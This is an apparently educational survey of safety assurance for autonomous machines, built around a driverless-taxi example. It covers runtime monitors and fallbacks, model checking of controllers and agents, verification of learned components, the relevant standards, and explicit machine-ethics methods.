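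If a taxi keeps a gap of 25.7 metres and the car in front brakes at 10 m/s², the taxi could hit it at about 17 km/h without breaking the rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails in this case. The taxi cannot determine how hard another car can brake, and assuming that every car could stop instantly would make normal traffic impossible. The researchers want regulators to set the values the rule assumes, because setting them means deciding which risks a driver may take.

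On a busy street, other drivers will move into the larger, 40-metre gap, and the taxi will have to drop back each time. When someone cuts in close, the gap becomes unsafe and the guarantee no longer holds. RSS holds the other driver responsible but still requires the taxi to brake.

RSS also cannot protect a taxi surrounded by traffic if a neighbouring car swerves into it, because it aims only to stop the taxi from causing crashes. It does not correct sensor errors either. If the sensors place the front car 30 metres away when it is really 20, the monitor will apply the formula correctly to the wrong distance. Cars that are safe individually can still obstruct each other. Sifakis and Harel describe four cars at a four-way stop, each obeying the right-of-way rule and waiting for another to go.

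### When stopping is not safe

The trusted controller needs a fallback, which for a road vehicle usually means stopping. A plane cannot stop in flight, so it needs a different fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an automatic system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground by rolling the wings and pulling up. The mine drone also cannot simply land where it is.

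Stopping can also be the wrong choice on a road. A taxi might stop on a tram line or a level crossing, and the Waymo cars that waited during the San Francisco power cut blocked emergency vehicles. Harel and colleagues mention a passenger who urgently asks to get out where it isn't safe. Pulling over can be wrong too. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 was trying to pull out of traffic after the collision, when it should have stayed where it was.

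The taxi therefore needs several fallbacks, and the choice depends on what still works:

| What fails | What the taxi can still use | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| One of several overlapping cameras | All other sensors | Finish the trip at a lower speed, then return to the depot |
| Long-range sensors | Short-range sensors, map and brakes | Slow down and stop at the nearest clear kerb |
| Main computer | Backup computer and brakes | Stop in the lane, switch on the hazard lights and alert the office |

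The option in the last row works only if the backup computer has its own power and its own connection to the brakes. It also needs a stopping path to follow. The main computer could send it a new one every tenth of a second, so that a recent path is available if the main computer fails. Even a recent path can be wrong if a cyclist has just moved into it, so the backup should also have a simple obstacle sensor.

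A monitor that predicts further ahead can prevent some bad stops. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one that predicts whether a command would leave the vehicle both safe and able to complete its mission. If it would not, the vehicle slows down and stays in its lane. The taxi could apply the same principle at a level crossing by not entering until there is room for it on the far side.

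IEEE 7009, a standard for designing fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, covers fallbacks of this sort (IEEE, 2024). According to StandICT.eu's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, engineers can use it to test how safely a system fails, grade the result on a scale from weak to strong, and certify it. The standard also explains how to improve a system that gets a poor grade. A scale is more useful here than a pass mark because a taxi that can only stop in its lane has a much weaker fallback than one that can reach the kerb with a broken sensor. The company still has to work out which places in its own city are dangerous to stop in.

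### How the safety layer fails

A monitor may miss the same things as the system it checks. Suppose the main software overlooks one pedestrian in 1,000, and so does the monitor. If their errors are independent, both will miss about one pedestrian in a million. If they use the same perception software, both will miss one in 1,000, and the monitor adds nothing. Even if only a tenth of the main software's misses have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as glare, both will miss about one in 10,000, a hundred times as many as if their errors were independent.

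Components that look independent often share data. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes the standard Simplex design as one in which both controllers receive the same sensor data. The safety layer in *Synergistic Simplex* takes lane positions from the learned driver it supervises, so it offers no protection when those positions are wrong. The researchers defend this choice by pointing out that the car needs correct lane positions to drive safely anyway.

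Waymo calls its validation layer independent and describes it as a "hard backstop" that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. But the layer is partly AI, and the model that proposes the paths also produces signals for validating them. Waymo does not explain in either post how much the layer and the model share, and an assessor should ask. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend at least two independent sensing systems that can each detect any given object. For the taxi, the monitor could use radar and a simple rule that anything solid in the path counts as an obstacle.

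The monitor also has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so its guarantee no longer holds if the monitor or the trusted controller crashes. *S3A* therefore puts both on a separate chip, where a fault or an attack on the main computer is less likely to reach them.

**False alarms are a hazard as well as a nuisance.** Suppose a monitor checks the road ten times a second and wrongly triggers hard braking once in a million checks. In a taxi that drives ten hours a day, it would make 360,000 checks a day, so the taxi would brake hard for no reason about once every three days. In a fleet of 300 taxis, this would happen more than 100 times a day, and each time another vehicle could hit the taxi from behind.

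Engineers can require three alarms in a row before the taxi brakes. This removes most isolated errors but does little about a shadow that looks like an obstacle in every image. It also delays braking by 0.2 seconds, so at 40 km/h the designers must add 2.2 metres to the switching distance. Uber's braking delay in Tempe had the same purpose but was far too long.

Finally, a correct rule can rest on an assumption that is no longer true. The 25.7-metre gap depends on the taxi braking at 4 m/s² or better, and worn tyres on a wet road may not manage that. The company should monitor its assumptions along with its rules. The taxi can measure its braking at ordinary stops and increase its following distance if the braking weakens. Assumptions about learned components are harder to check this way. Sifakis and Harel suggest "relative verification", in which engineers prove that the written parts are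 correct, assuming the learned parts work. They think this is the best proof available for a machine with both, but engineers must still find out how often the learned parts are wrong.

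## Verifying the decisions: proof for written programs, evidence for learned ones

Engineers can check every choice that the taxi's pull-over program could make, so they try to prove that written parts like this one are correct. They collect evidence about how often the learned parts are wrong, because nobody can check every image that the taxi's cameras might record.

### Checking every state of a small program

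A tester runs a program many times and looks for mistakes, whereas a model checker examines every state the program can reach. Engineers give this tool a model, which lists the possible states and the steps between them, and a property, which is a precise statement that should hold on every run. The tool either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks it.

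Suppose a taxi with a minor fault has to cross a cycle lane to reach the kerb. Its controller has five modes, and a sensor reports whether the cycle lane is clear or occupied, so the model has ten states. At every step the model allows either reading, because a cyclist can appear at any time. The controller then chooses its next mode:

| Current mode | Next mode if the lane is clear | Next mode if the lane is occupied |
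|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driving, or searching if there is a fault | Driving, or searching if there is a fault |
| Searching | Turning in | Searching |
| Turning in | Straightening up | Straightening up |
| Straightening up | Stopped | Stopped |
| Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

Engineers write the properties in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on", and ◇ means "at some moment from now on". A safety property states that something bad never happens, and a liveness property states that something good eventually does. With "crossing" standing for either turning in or straightening up, the taxi needs one of each:

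- Safety: □ ¬(crossing ∧ occupied). The taxi is never crossing the cycle lane while the lane is occupied.
- Liveness: □ (searching → ◇ stopped). Whenever the taxi starts searching, it eventually stops.

The safety property fails, and the model checker returns this counterexample:

1. Driving, lane clear.
2. Searching, lane clear.
3. Turning in, lane clear.
4. Straightening up, lane occupied.

A cyclist came up on the inside after the taxi checked the lane, and the taxi did not check again. The repair changes one cell of the table so that, if the lane becomes occupied while the taxi is turning in, the taxi steers back and resumes searching. The repaired controller can reach eight of the ten states, but not the two dangerous ones.

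The liveness property still fails, because the lane might stay occupied for ever. The repair also creates a second endless loop, in which the taxi starts to turn in, meets a cyclist, steers back and tries again. A time limit solves both problems by making the taxi give up and stop in its own lane after 60 steps. But if the timer restarts each time the taxi begins to turn in, the second loop remains. A model checker would immediately find this error, which an engineer could easily overlook.

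The engineers could instead leave out the timer and assume that the cycle lane will eventually be clear for two steps in a row. The liveness property then holds, but the assumption sets no deadline, and on a busy cycle route the wait might be an hour. The time limit is better because it doesn't depend on what cyclists do.

Real controllers have far more states. Each extra yes-or-no reading doubles the number of combinations, so 20 more readings multiply it by about a million. Model checkers can group similar states, but engineers still have to leave things out of the model.

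### Checking what an agent believes

A belief-desire-intention agent stores its beliefs, goals and plans as explicit statements, so a model checker can examine those too. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes this method. It replaces the usual safety property, □ ¬bad (nothing bad ever happens), with □ **B** ¬bad, where **B** means "the agent believes", so the property concerns only the agent's beliefs.

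This makes the proof much easier, because the engineers no longer have to model the road. They work out what information the agent could receive, and the tool tries every combination, sensible or not. One example is a cruise-control agent with four inputs: the distance ahead is safe, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking. These give 16 combinations, including some in which the driver presses both pedals at once. The researchers proved that the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe, and they proved the same kind of property for changing lanes.

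They used a tool called AJPF, which checks the agent's program itself instead of a simplified model of it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that this is the same code the agent will run in operation. The checking is done before the agent runs, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it can take a long time. For a satellite controller that had to cope with thruster failures, Dennis and colleagues needed an hour and 19 minutes to check one property across 16,609 states.

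If engineers prove in this way that the taxi's agent never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, then the agent will not turn in while it believes the cycle lane is occupied, whatever the sensors report. This rules out programming errors such as a new pickup plan that skips the check.

The proof does not guarantee that the lane is empty. Dennis and colleagues stress that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not their effects. Their cruise-control proof assumes that another part of the car correctly determines whether the distance is safe. An agent also cannot avoid a danger that its designers gave it no way to represent. A taxi with no beliefs about trams can pull out in front of one without violating the property. A taxi that never moves also satisfies the property, so the engineers need liveness properties as well.

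Engineers can strengthen the result by adding assumptions about the world. Dennis and colleagues did this for a robot searching a three-by-three grid for someone trapped in rubble. They first proved that the robot either believes it has seen a person or visits every square. They then assumed that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays still, and proved that the robot finds the person. This second proof does not apply if the person can crawl from an unsearched square to a searched one. Engineers using this method have to write down the assumption that the person stays still, so a rescue worker could object to it.

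Checking an agent's goals may matter as much as checking its actions. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes reliability from "beneficiality", whether a system works for people's benefit. If a robot intends harm, people would prefer it to be unreliable. Engineers can at least check which goals an explicit agent can adopt, but they cannot do this for a network that has no written goals.

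### The space-debris gripper

*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) applies these methods to an existing robot that removes space debris. The spacecraft uses a robotic arm to grasp a dead rocket motor by its nozzle and pull it closer. A depth camera produces a cloud of points, and the software filters it, looks for smooth patches on the nozzle, proposes several grasps and picks the best.

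The team began by drawing a model of the system's parts. This led them to split one block of code into two, one for processing the image and one for choosing the grasp, so that they could check each separately. They then wrote 20 requirements. The two main ones are that the system must grasp the target at the best point and draw it closer, and that it must not collide with the target. The other 18 spell these out.

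They entered the requirements in FRET, a NASA tool that accepts a restricted form of English. Each sentence must name a component and what it "shall" satisfy, and may add a condition and a time. FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic and draws a diagram of its meaning, so engineers can check that they wrote what they meant.

Mistakes can survive this step. One requirement calls for the software to generate "several candidate grasping points", but the formal version only requires the number of candidates to be zero or more, which is true of any program. Proving it would show nothing about the software, so somebody should read the formal requirements as critically as the code.

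The team used Dafny, a program verifier, to check the software that filters the image and chooses the grasp. The programmer states what must be true before each piece of code runs and what must be true afterwards, and an automatic theorem prover tries to show that the second always follows from the first. Dafny confirmed, among other things, that:

- the filtered cloud is never empty and never larger than the original;
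- the chosen grasp is one of the candidates, and the best of them by the team's criteria;
- the software raises a warning if it finds no grasp.

These proofs apply to a Dafny version the team translated by hand from the robot's Python code. Dafny lacked some of the library functions the Python code used, so the team wrote simpler ones. To prove that the cloud is never empty, they also added a rule that returns the original cloud if the filter would remove every point. The proof holds for the robot only if the Python code behaves the same way. Dafny also uses mathematically exact numbers, while the robot's computer rounds its numbers.

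The team turned eight requirements into runtime monitors, including those on gripping force, pulling distance and where the gripper makes contact. In this study the monitors checked log files after each run, so they could not have stopped a violation as it happened. The team tested them in a simulator and on a physical test bed with two robot arms, one of which moved the target as if it were weightless.

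The simulated robot met every monitored requirement, but at first the physical one did not. It was supposed to pull the target between 0.3 and 0.5 metres, but the arm's safety mode stopped it earlier. It was also supposed to grip with a force of 180 newtons, the gripper's maximum, but did not always reach that. The researchers lowered the minimum distance to 0.2 metres and accepted any force from 100 to 180 newtons, and the robot then passed.

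Changing a requirement after a failed test is reasonable if the requirement was wrong. The team chose the new force range through experiments, which is better than writing down whatever the hardware could achieve. Still, engineers have to trace such a change back to the hazard. If the taxi's brakes turned out to be weaker than required, engineers who accepted them would also have to recalculate the 25 km/h limit beside parked vans.

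To test the monitors, the researchers introduced one fault, a grip of only 40 newtons. The target slipped out of the gripper, and the monitors for force and pulling distance both reported a violation. The test showed that these two monitors can detect an obvious fault, but not how many subtler faults they would miss.

Three requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. The team placed the camera at the right distance by hand, checked the arm's path by watching it, and kept the target still. Real debris may tumble, and the researchers acknowledge that a working system would need a way to detect this.

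### Handing over a table leg

Proof, simulation and experiment can also correct one another. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016), a robot called BERT 2 hands a table leg to a person. The robot should let go only if the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers wanted at least 95% of handovers to succeed for factory use and at least 60% for research.

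They began with a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely a property is to hold. They had no measurements yet, so they assumed each of the three sensors was right 95% of the time. All three would then be right together in about 86% of readings, but the modelled robot could keep trying for 100 seconds, so its calculated success rate was 99.9995%.

In the first 100 simulations, only 80 handovers succeeded. The simulated robot sometimes dropped the leg, which the model did not account for. The team then had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times, and it dropped the leg three times. Finally, ten volunteers each attempted ten handovers, and 88 of the 100 succeeded.

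The team now corrected the simulator, making the physics more realistic and adding the sensor errors they had seen. It gave 439 successes in 500 runs, or 87.8%. Putting the measured sensor errors into the formal model was not enough, and it still gave nearly 100%. The measured rates were for a whole handover, but the model applied them to each reading and let the robot try again. With one reading per handover, the calculation became:

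| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The pressure sensor works (92.9%) and the location sensor works (96.9%) | 90.0% |
| The robot also keeps its grip (98%) | 88.2% |
| The robot's software also avoids crashing (99.8%) | 88.0% |

The three methods now agreed on a success rate of about 88%, so the robot was good enough for research but not for the factory. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had adjusted the model and the simulator using error rates from the experiment, so neither gave an independent estimate. Webster and colleagues also warn that the close match overstates the simulator's accuracy, since it was less accurate on the individual kinds of failure.

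The better argument for combining methods is that each revealed something the others had not. Simulation revealed the dropped legs and the software crash, which happened once in 500 runs and never in the experiment. The experiment provided realistic error rates, and trying to put them into the model exposed the mistake about repeated readings.

All three methods provided little evidence about the most important safety requirement, that the robot must not release the leg to someone who isn't ready. The volunteers were always ready, so the experiment never tested it. The formal model gave a 100% probability that the robot would meet the requirement, but the modelled person was always ready too, and the team had set the rate of false readiness readings to zero because it had no cases from which to measure that rate. The simulated robot passed all 53 relevant tests, but the simulator's check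 relied on the sensor readings, so it could not reveal a sensor error.

Engineers still have no agreed way to combine such results. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues ask whether a single number can express the combined confidence from a proof, a simulation and an experiment, and how engineers can be sure that all three check the same property. In the handover study, the three sometimes checked different properties.

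### Six stages for a learned component

No one can write down what a pedestrian looks like as a formula, so the taxi's vision software needs a different approach. The University of York's method, set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), has six stages that run alongside development. It starts from the safety requirements for the whole machine. For the taxi's zebra-crossing requirement, with its 99% detection rate for each group of pedestrians, the stages might go as follows:

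1. Define the component's job. The vision software finds pedestrians, and the planner decides what to do about them. The team records which other parts could compensate for a missed pedestrian, such as radar.
2. Set requirements for the component. These cover its performance, such as the 99% figure, and its robustness, such as still meeting that figure in rain or with a dirty lens.
3. Specify and check the data. The team needs enough examples of each group in each condition. If wheelchair users make up 1% of pedestrians and one image in 20 shows rain at night, a random set of 100,000 pedestrian images contains only about 50 of wheelchair users in those conditions. The team has to collect more deliberately.
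4. Train the model, and record why the team chose this type of network and these settings.
5. Verify it with data that the developers have not seen, or with mathematical proof where that is possible.
6. Install it in the taxi and test it there. A network that passed on a large computer may behave differently once engineers have compressed it to fit the taxi's chip.

The team often has to return to an earlier stage. If the software misses wheelchair users at stage 5, the cause may be too few images at stage 3 or a badly worded requirement at stage 2.

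*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and reports that following all of it produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. A complete set of documents shows that the team considered each question, but it doesn't show that 99% is good enough, because that figure comes from the safety requirements for the whole taxi.

Chance and colleagues note that AMLAS suits components that learn from labelled examples before release. It fits less well when a machine learns by trial and error, because the machine then generates its own data. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method for this case, using a delivery vehicle as its example. The designers choose a reward at stage 4, but the reward affects where the vehicle goes during training and therefore what data it collects, and data collection belongs to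 stage 3. If a taxi loses points for every near miss, for example, it may learn to avoid busy crossings and so gain little experience of them.

### Proving that small changes don't matter

Engineers can prove some things about a trained network, and the most common is local robustness. This means that small changes to one particular input do not change the network's answer. Let *a* be an image that the network correctly labels "pedestrian". For any image *x*, let *s*(*x*) be the score the network gives to "pedestrian" and *r*(*x*) the highest score it gives to any other label. The network is locally robust at *a*, with tolerance ε, if:

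*s*(*x*) > *r*(*x*) for every *x* in which each pixel value differs from its value in *a* by at most ε.

Testing cannot establish this, since there are far too many such images. A verifier instead calculates limits on what the network could output for all of them at once. A toy network with only two pixels, *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4, and a tolerance of 0.1 shows how. The network has two artificial neurons, each of which replaces a negative result with zero:

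- *u* = max(0, *p* − *q*)
- *v* = max(0, *p* + *q* − 1)

The margin between the scores, *s* − *r*, is *u* − *v* + 0.1. The verifier has to show that it is always positive:

1. **Find the limits.** Here *p* lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and *q* between 0.3 and 0.5, so *u* lies between 0 and 0.4 and *v* between 0 and 0.2. The margin is therefore at least 0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1. This proves nothing, because it combines the lowest *u* with the highest *v*, and no single image produces both.
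2. **Split the problem.** If *p* + *q* is at most 1, then *v* is zero and the margin is at least 0.1. If *p* + *q* is more than 1, the margin simplifies to 1.1 − 2*q*. Since *q* is at most 0.5, this is also at least 0.1.
3. **Combine the cases.** The margin is positive in both, so the network is robust at this tolerance.

If the tolerance is 0.2, the proof fails. The verifier can return the image *p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.6, for which the margin is −0.1 and the network's output is no longer "pedestrian".

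Each neuron that might or might not output zero can double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons could produce over a billion. Good verifiers calculate tighter limits first, so they have to split far fewer neurons into cases.

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. The organisers ran every tool on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition, which again compared the tools on speed and on how well they scale.

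Networks in the 2022 competition ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons to an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because a verifier may handle a large network at a tiny tolerance and fail on a smaller one at a larger tolerance. In 2026, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues still list scalability as an unsolved problem, along with the narrow range of properties that engineers can express.

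That narrow range is the more serious limitation for the taxi. A proof of local robustness covers only one image and its near copies. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves slightly in front of a white wall, some pixels change from white to almost black, which is far outside any useful tolerance. The proof therefore covers faint camera noise but not a person taking a step, and it doesn't cover images of other pedestrians. If the network mislabels the original image, the proof shows only that it mislabels the near copies in the same way.

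A proof about a whole machine must cover more than its network. Some methods combine a small network with equations for the vehicle's motion and calculate every position the vehicle could reach. In the underwater inspection project that Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues describe, researchers verified parts of the control loop as well as the networks that interpret sonar images. Another approach uses a "shield" that blocks any action that would break a safety rule, both while the machine is learning by trial and error and after release. The shield's guarantee depends on a model of the surroundings, and engineers find it hard to make that model both useful and correct.

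### General-purpose models as controllers

Some developers now control machines with models not trained for one narrow job. Some use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and ordinary language into driving commands. Others connect a general-purpose language model directly to a robot. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested such language models on a simulated humanoid in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), and the best succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is remarkable for models that nobody designed to control a body, but well short of the 95% that the handover team wanted for a factory. Success rates also don't measure safety, since a robot can knock someone over and still finish its task.

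Every method in this section is harder to apply to these controllers. A model checker needs a manageable list of inputs, but a passenger can say anything. Local robustness needs a measure of how close two inputs are, which is hard to define for language. "Stop after the crossing" and "stop on the crossing" differ by one word but mean different things, while "pull over" and "let me out here" share no words and may mean the same thing. The third stage of AMLAS requires control over the training data, but a taxi company that buys a general-purpose model may not know what the data were. The supplier may also replace the model, after which much of the old evidence no longer applies.

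Yu and colleagues tried to adapt the methods in their safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action driving system. They extended the usual hazard analysis to cover instructions as well as faults. For each of nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing or waiting at a junction, they considered what would happen if the car obeyed a dangerous instruction and what should happen if it obeyed a safe one. Their two main claims are that the car rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones.

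The second branch matters because a car that refused every instruction would pass the first. But the same instruction can belong in either branch. "Reverse" is safe in an empty car park but dangerous with a child behind the car, so the argument still depends on the car detecting the child. The case also applies to a simulator and to a car with only a camera.

The most promising answer is to limit what the general-purpose model can decide. It could interpret "let me out here" and propose a place to stop, and the small pull-over controller would then decide whether and when to cross the cycle lane. The proof about that controller holds whatever the model proposes, provided the model has no other way to steer.

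### What the standards ask for

The car and aviation industries have reached similar conclusions about learned components but differ on how much autonomy they are ready to consider. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It extends two existing standards, one on broken parts and the other on weaknesses in design. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data throughout its life, verify and validate it, monitor it in use, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a general pass mark for accuracy, so each company has to justify its own.

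Aviation has moved more cautiously. Chance and colleagues record that the first usable guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covered only Level 1, in which machine learning assists a person. EASA's 2024 concept paper added Level 2, in which people and AI work as a team, and left more autonomous systems for later. In it, EASA asks developers to verify the trained model and to verify it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer. A joint draft from the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, known as ED-324 or ARP6983, concentrates on models that finish learning before they enter service.

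Like AMLAS, all of these documents go from requirements to data, training, verification and use. For a driverless taxi, ISO/PAS 8800 is the obvious one to follow, though the second verification in the aviation guidance is worth adding. The designer of a pilotless aircraft has a harder problem, because EASA's concept paper does not cover the level of autonomy such an aircraft needs.

### Does a proof about a model tell us enough about the world?

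Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1980s about what a proof of a program can establish. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith recalled that an American early-warning system had once mistaken the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack. Smith argued that engineers can prove that a program fits a model, but not that the model fits the world. The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification* (1988), arguing that a proof can establish facts about an abstract algorithm but never about a physical machine, which can always fail in ways the mathematics leaves out.

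The handover study supports the critics. Its first formal model gave a success rate of 99.9995%, and the calculation was correct, but the robot succeeded only 88% of the time. Anyone who had read only the proof would have greatly overestimated the robot's reliability, and the extra decimal places would have made the figure more convincing.

Dennis and colleagues accept much of the criticism but draw a different conclusion. They agree that nobody can be certain what a machine's actions will lead to. However, engineers who try to model the whole world bury their assumptions so deep that even they may overlook them. Dennis and colleagues argue that it is better to prove things about the decisions alone, then state separately what the world has to be like for those decisions to turn out well.

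Proof also finds real errors. Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues cite a comparison on Mars rover software in which three formal techniques were each better than ordinary testing at finding errors that arise when several parts of a program run at once. Such errors may depend on an order of events that testers rarely produce but that an exhaustive search is good at finding.

Neither approach fully solves the problem of stating the property to be checked. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the Highway Code's advice not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Whether a taxi obeys this advice depends on what the other driver does next, so engineers have to assume limits on other drivers' behaviour before they can prove that it will. If a driver exceeds those limits, the proof no longer applies.

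The critics are right that a proof alone should not persuade anyone that a taxi is safe. But their argument counts against relying on proof alone, and not against using it. A company can list what each proof takes for granted and check those things by other means. For the pull-over controller, the list might begin like this:

| What the proof takes for granted | How to check it |
|---|---|
| "Clear" means that no cyclist is near | Measure how often the sensors miss cyclists, by day and night and in rain |
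| The taxi can steer back once it has started to turn in | Try it on a track, with worn tyres and a wet road |
| The program in the taxi matches the model | Check the program itself, or compare its logs with the model |
| The controller checks the lane often enough | Calculate how far a cyclist travels between checks |

The last item is easy to forget because the model contains steps but no seconds or metres. The proof is equally valid whether a step lasts a tenth of a second or a whole second. A cyclist riding at 25 km/h covers 0.7 metres in a tenth of a second but almost 7 metres in a second, which is more than enough to arrive beside a taxi that has just detected a clear lane.

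## Building ethical choices into the machine

The pull-over controller makes a taxi wait for a gap in the cycle lane. Its designers have already decided that a cyclist's safety matters more than a passenger's time, so the controller only has to follow their rule. Some researchers want machines to make part of that judgement themselves.

### When a machine needs to reason about ethics

Winfield, Michael and colleagues use four categories from the philosopher James Moor in their editorial *Machine Ethics*. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose behaviour can help or harm people. An implicit ethical agent is a machine designed to avoid unethical outcomes, while an explicit ethical agent can reason about ethics. A full ethical agent can also make moral judgements and justify them, and by Moor's definition it needs consciousness and free will.

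A taxi that always gives way at a zebra crossing is an implicit ethical agent. It would be an explicit one if it weighed the harm of delaying an ambulance against the danger of edging past a red light before deciding what to do.

Designers should settle ethical choices before launch wherever they can, because a fixed rule is easier to verify and easier for the public to object to. Explicit ethical reasoning by the machine becomes useful when values conflict in more combinations than anyone can list. A rule can tell a driverless taxi to move over for an ambulance, but a rule covering every mixture of red light, wet road and cyclist alongside is much harder to write. Farrell and colleagues describe a current research agenda on "moral traffic agents", which are meant to help vehicles deal with ambiguous rules and competing goals.

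Engineers have tried four main methods:

| Method | In the taxi | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed constraints | Never enter an occupied crossing | Easy to check | No answer when every option breaks a constraint |
| Ranked principles | Hit a bollard rather than a person | Always gives an answer, with readable reasons | Ignores how likely each harm is |
| Predicted consequences | Simulate each manoeuvre and compare the harm | Adapts to the situation | Depends on the simulation |
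| Learning from human judgements | Train on choices that people approved | Covers cases nobody wrote a rule for | Can copy people's prejudices, and is hard to prove correct |

Selmer Bringsjord's team used constraints in a robot that guards a prisoner of war. The robot's logic specifies which actions are forbidden, permitted or obligatory, including whether the robot may hit back when the prisoner attacks.

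Michael and Susan Anderson's GenEth system learns to make ethical choices. The Andersons tested it by asking five ethicists whether they would have made the same choices as the system, and agreement ranged from 75% to 100% depending on the subject. Critics object that such tests assess only the decision and not the reasoning behind it. A machine could make the same choices as the ethicists for bad reasons and then choose wrongly in the next case.

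### The robot that rescues others

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested a "consequence engine" on small wheeled robots. The engine simulates a robot's possible moves and estimates how dangerous each would be for everyone nearby. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second the engine could look ten seconds ahead for each of about 30 moves before starting again.

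In their simplest example, a robot and a person are both approaching a hole. The engine scores safety as 0, a low-speed collision as 4 and a fall into the hole as 10:

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move that is least dangerous for the person. In this case it moves ahead and to the right, and bumps into the person to keep them out of the hole.

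In the experiments, a second robot stood in for the person, and the hole was a marked area that this robot could not detect. When the ethical robot was alone, it always avoided the hole. When one other robot was in danger, the ethical robot saved it in every run by driving into its path, which made it swerve away.

The team then sent two robots towards the hole at once. In a blog post of the same name, Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs:

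| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Rescued both | 3 |
| Rescued one | 16 |
| Rescued neither | 14 |

The robot usually had time to save one of the two, but videos showed that it often started towards one, detected the danger to the other, turned, and reached neither in time. Winfield calls this dithering. The engine kept no memory of its last choice, so it chose again every half second.

The team deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two because it thought ethicists should write it. That is reasonable for deciding whom to save, but a rule for finishing a rescue once it has begun is ordinary engineering. Belief-desire-intention agents already commit to their plans in this way.

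The success with one robot also depended on favourable conditions. Overhead cameras tracked every position, and a laptop ran the simulations. The robot in danger was programmed to avoid collisions, whereas a person might not swerve, or might step backwards into the hole.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine as an agent on a five-by-five grid and checked it with a model checker. They proved that if the robot believes a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that this person has fallen into the hole. They could not prove that nobody falls in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. The proof also does not cover the situation that caused the dithering, because in this model the robot never had a safe path to both people at once.

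### A ranked list for an unmanned aircraft

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) proved in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* that an agent chooses the most ethical plan available, to the best of its beliefs. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers, illustrates the method with an unmanned aircraft.

The aircraft normally follows plans that engineers have already checked against the rules of the air. It uses its ethical principles only if it has no plan for the situation or its plan isn't working. It then gets alternative plans from a separate planner, which labels each one with the principles it might break.

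Suppose the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a member of staff has strayed onto the area to the right. The principles, from least to most serious, are:

1. Do not damage your own aircraft.
2. Do not hit airport equipment.
3. Do not hit people.
4. Do not hit a crewed aircraft.

| Plan | Principles at risk | Most serious |
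|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Turn right | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| Continue straight on | 4 | 4 |

The agent compares plans by the most serious principle each might break, so it turns left. If two plans tie, it compares the other principles they might break. In another example, the aircraft is low on fuel and can find no safe landing site. The agent chooses to land on an empty road rather than in a field with power lines, because both risk damaging critical infrastructure but the field also risks a collision with objects on the ground.

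In a third case, another aircraft approaches head-on and keeps matching the agent's turns. The researchers verified that whenever the agent's chosen plan broke a principle, every plan it had not yet tried broke one at least as serious. The model had 54 states, and each property took less than half a minute to check.

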